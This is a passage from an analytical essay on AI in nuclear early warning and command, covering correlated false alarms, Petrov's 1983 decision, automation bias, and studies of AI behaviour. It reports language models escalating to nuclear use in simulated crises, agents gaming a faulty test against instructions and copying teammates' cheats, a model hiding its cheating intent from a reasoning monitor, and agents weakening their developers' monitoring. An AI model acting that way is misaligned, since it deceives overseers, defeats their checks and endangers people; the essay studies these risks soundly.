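A second system can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's. If the two have the same error rate, both will raise a false alarm on only about one day in a million, and an alarm from both then means a 99 per cent chance of a real attack. But if both systems use the same AI model, the second may repeat most of the first one's mistakes.

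| Share of the first system's false alarms that the second repeats because of a shared fault | Chance of a real attack when both raise the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the bottom row the second alarm adds almost nothing, though officers who see two screens agree may feel much more certain.

A government could therefore make its warnings less reliable by buying better software. Suppose it replaces two independent systems with two copies of an AI model. Each copy raises a tenth as many false alarms as an old system, but the copies share 90 per cent of their errors. When both raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is now 53 per cent, compared with 99 per cent before. Pairing one copy with one of the old systems would have been safer.

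This is a common-cause failure of the kind Sagan found at Thule, but with AI the common cause can be harder to see. Two systems from different companies may have learned from the same data. Both may also depend on similar simulations, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. To find out how much the systems share, engineers would have to give both the same unusual inputs and compare their mistakes.

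The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, a single alarm from the original system has a 91 per cent chance of being real. The sensors are no better than before, and the 1 in 100 estimate may rest on fears that the alarm itself raised.

### Petrov and the human check

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he told them it was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

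Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The five reports repeated the same error, so they were not independent evidence of an attack. Petrov could see this because he knew something about how a war might begin that the system did not take into account.

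A modern AI system could also consider the size of an attack, and might recognize sunlight on clouds better than any officer, but its designers would have to anticipate the problem or give it relevant examples. Petrov's reasoning could also have failed, because a rival might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. Nobody knows whether another officer would have made the same choice, or whether Soviet leaders would have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the warning.

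People often check machines less well than Petrov did. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. Those with the aid were more likely to miss problems that it did not report, and they followed its bad advice even when reliable gauges contradicted it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery killed the two crew members of a British Tornado after its software misidentified the aircraft as a missile. The soldiers had very little time to question the identification.

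The false-alarm calculation shows how much automation bias matters. Suppose an officer reviews every alarm and always confirms a real attack. If the officer also confirms one false alarm in ten, a confirmed alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, up from 9 per cent before review. If the officer trusts the software enough to confirm nine false alarms in ten, the chance is 10 per cent. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, and none of the public pledges sets a standard that would distinguish between them.

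Armed forces could measure the difference by feeding simulated attacks into routine shifts and counting how many their officers reject. They would have to keep the simulations off the live network, because a test tape helped cause a false alarm in 1962. They would also have to reward officers who rejected an alarm for good reasons. Petrov's superiors instead reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alert.

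### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Software that assesses a warning faster can either give leaders longer to think or let them fire sooner. Suppose AI cut the time needed to assess a warning and order a launch from Pimpale's figure of fifteen minutes to eight. In an attack by intercontinental missiles, leaders would gain seven minutes, which they could use to check the evidence or call the other side.

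Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and AI might leave a government just enough time to launch on warning. A government that expected to lose its silos could then plan to launch the missiles in them based on an assessment that people had barely examined. Those missiles would survive only if the government fired them early, which Waltz's requirement rules out.

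Whether AI repairs or repeats organizational failure depends mostly on how well a state's nuclear force could survive an attack. A state with secure submarines can set its warning system to report only strong evidence, because it could still retaliate if the system missed an attack. A state that relies on exposed missiles could lose its ability to retaliate, so it has to accept more false alarms and give its officers less time to reject them. AI could improve warning in both states without changing this difference.

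Faster warning might even weaken the force over time. If AI made launch on warning look more dependable, officers would have a better argument for diverting money from shelters and submarines.

### Language models in simulated crises

Warning software has a fairly narrow task, but a language model that advises leaders has to judge intentions and risks. Researchers have begun to test such judgments in simulations.

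Early results were discouraging. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, as Payne recounts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies tested models that are long out of date.

Payne's own study had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender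 to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
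| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model made even a minimal concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than conceding, or that the models treated conceding as a risk to their reputations.

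Only one of the three cases of all-out war was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice through the accident rule, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled", in the other. The accidents led to all-out war because GPT-5.2 had already escalated almost that far. Sagan's point about human organizations applies here too, since the same slip does much more harm when forces are on alert.

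Time limits seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious if tested only in open-ended games. Gemini twice made the mistake of citing GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

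This makes it harder for a government to test an AI adviser before relying on it. Most tests would take place in peacetime, although the adviser's most important work would come when time was running out. Staff could simulate a deadline, as Payne did, but they would not know whether the model would respond the same way to a real one.

The games are weak evidence of what a model would recommend to a real president. They had winners and losers, and the players had no allies, voters or colleagues to restrain them. No people played the same games for comparison. Newer models might also behave differently, and the contrast between Claude and the other two suggests that the choice of model matters.

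However, the study exposes a problem for Waltz. His argument depends on leaders who fear what could happen to them and their countries, and a model suffers no harm when it loses a simulated war. Its advice could still be sound if it had learned to give proper weight to human losses, and the leader it advised would still be afraid. But if leaders stopped relying on their own judgement in a crisis, their fear would do less to restrain them.

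### Can software avoid an organization's bad habits?

Some of the failures Sagan described come from the interests of military officers and their services. An AI system has no career tied to a particular weapon. If it had been asked which weapons would best survive an attack, it might have recommended submarines years before the admirals wanted them.

But an AI can help only if somebody asks it the question and acts on the answer. Strategic Air Command could have resisted a computer's advice just as it resisted Wohlstetter's study. A service that buys its own AI can choose the AI's data and goals. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a commander who already favours an attack might persuade one too easily.

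AI has a better chance of repairing bounded rationality. An AI system can read far more reports than a human staff, and it has less need to accept the first option that seems good enough. But it can still draw the wrong conclusion from correct information. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat.

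Goal displacement, or chasing a measure instead of its purpose, has a close counterpart in AI called reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how reward hacking spreads, using 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and only 7 per cent of agents working alone did so. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated this way after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

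Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected by the reviewer. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Honest agents could discourage cheating by speaking up. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no one objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82 per cent of agents still cheating after one warning. A dangerous shortcut in a human organization can likewise be harder to stop once it has passed an inspection.

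Sagan also found that punishment teaches people to hide mistakes. Vaid describes a similar result by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to read an AI model's written reasoning and penalized signs of cheating during training. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. AI agents have also sometimes weakened their developers' monitoring. Replacing officers with AI agents would therefore not remove the incentive to satisfy an inspector instead of fixing a problem.

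AI has one advantage in learning from accidents. Investigators can run the same model on the same data many times, and when they find a fault, they can correct every copy. The American military, by contrast, left its faulty procedures unchanged after the Cuban missile crisis. But a bad correction to a model also reaches every copy. An organization still has to admit that an incident happened, and nuclear secrecy makes it easy not to.

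### From office agents to missile crews

Results from programming teams apply only partly to nuclear command. All of Vaid's tasks had one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the bad test in all 84 cases. When the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

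The results apply least to warning systems. A program that looks for rocket flames in satellite images does not read its teammates' work and has no rule to evade. It can still share faults with another system because of how it was designed and trained, but it would not pick them up by imitation.

They are more relevant to the routine work AI probably already does. Suppose a group of AI agents reviews maintenance records and certifies that missiles are safe. If one agent learned to satisfy a faulty checklist without finding out whether the equipment worked, others might copy it, and their commanders would see only a better safety record. The officers who rigged their missiles at Malmstrom left physical evidence, whereas these agents could leave hundreds of records that all look correct.

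The same kind of software could also strengthen control. It might compare maintenance logs with sensor readings and detect that a crew had changed its launch equipment, which would make unauthorized use harder. For this to work, the AI agents that inspect the weapons should not share a record with those that maintain them, and people should physically examine a random sample of the weapons. A military that adopted AI mainly to cut staff might drop the physical inspections first.

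Of the causes of accidents in Sagan's theory, tight coupling is the one AI is most likely to make worse. If one system detects a launch, a second interprets it and a third drafts the response, an error can pass through all three before an officer has read the first message. This can happen even if each system worked well when tested separately.

Kimball suggests that the nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, prevent a warning program from passing its conclusions to a planning program until an officer had checked them against separate evidence. The check would take a few minutes. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can accept that delay, but one that expects to lose its missiles within ten minutes will be tempted to switch the firebreak off.
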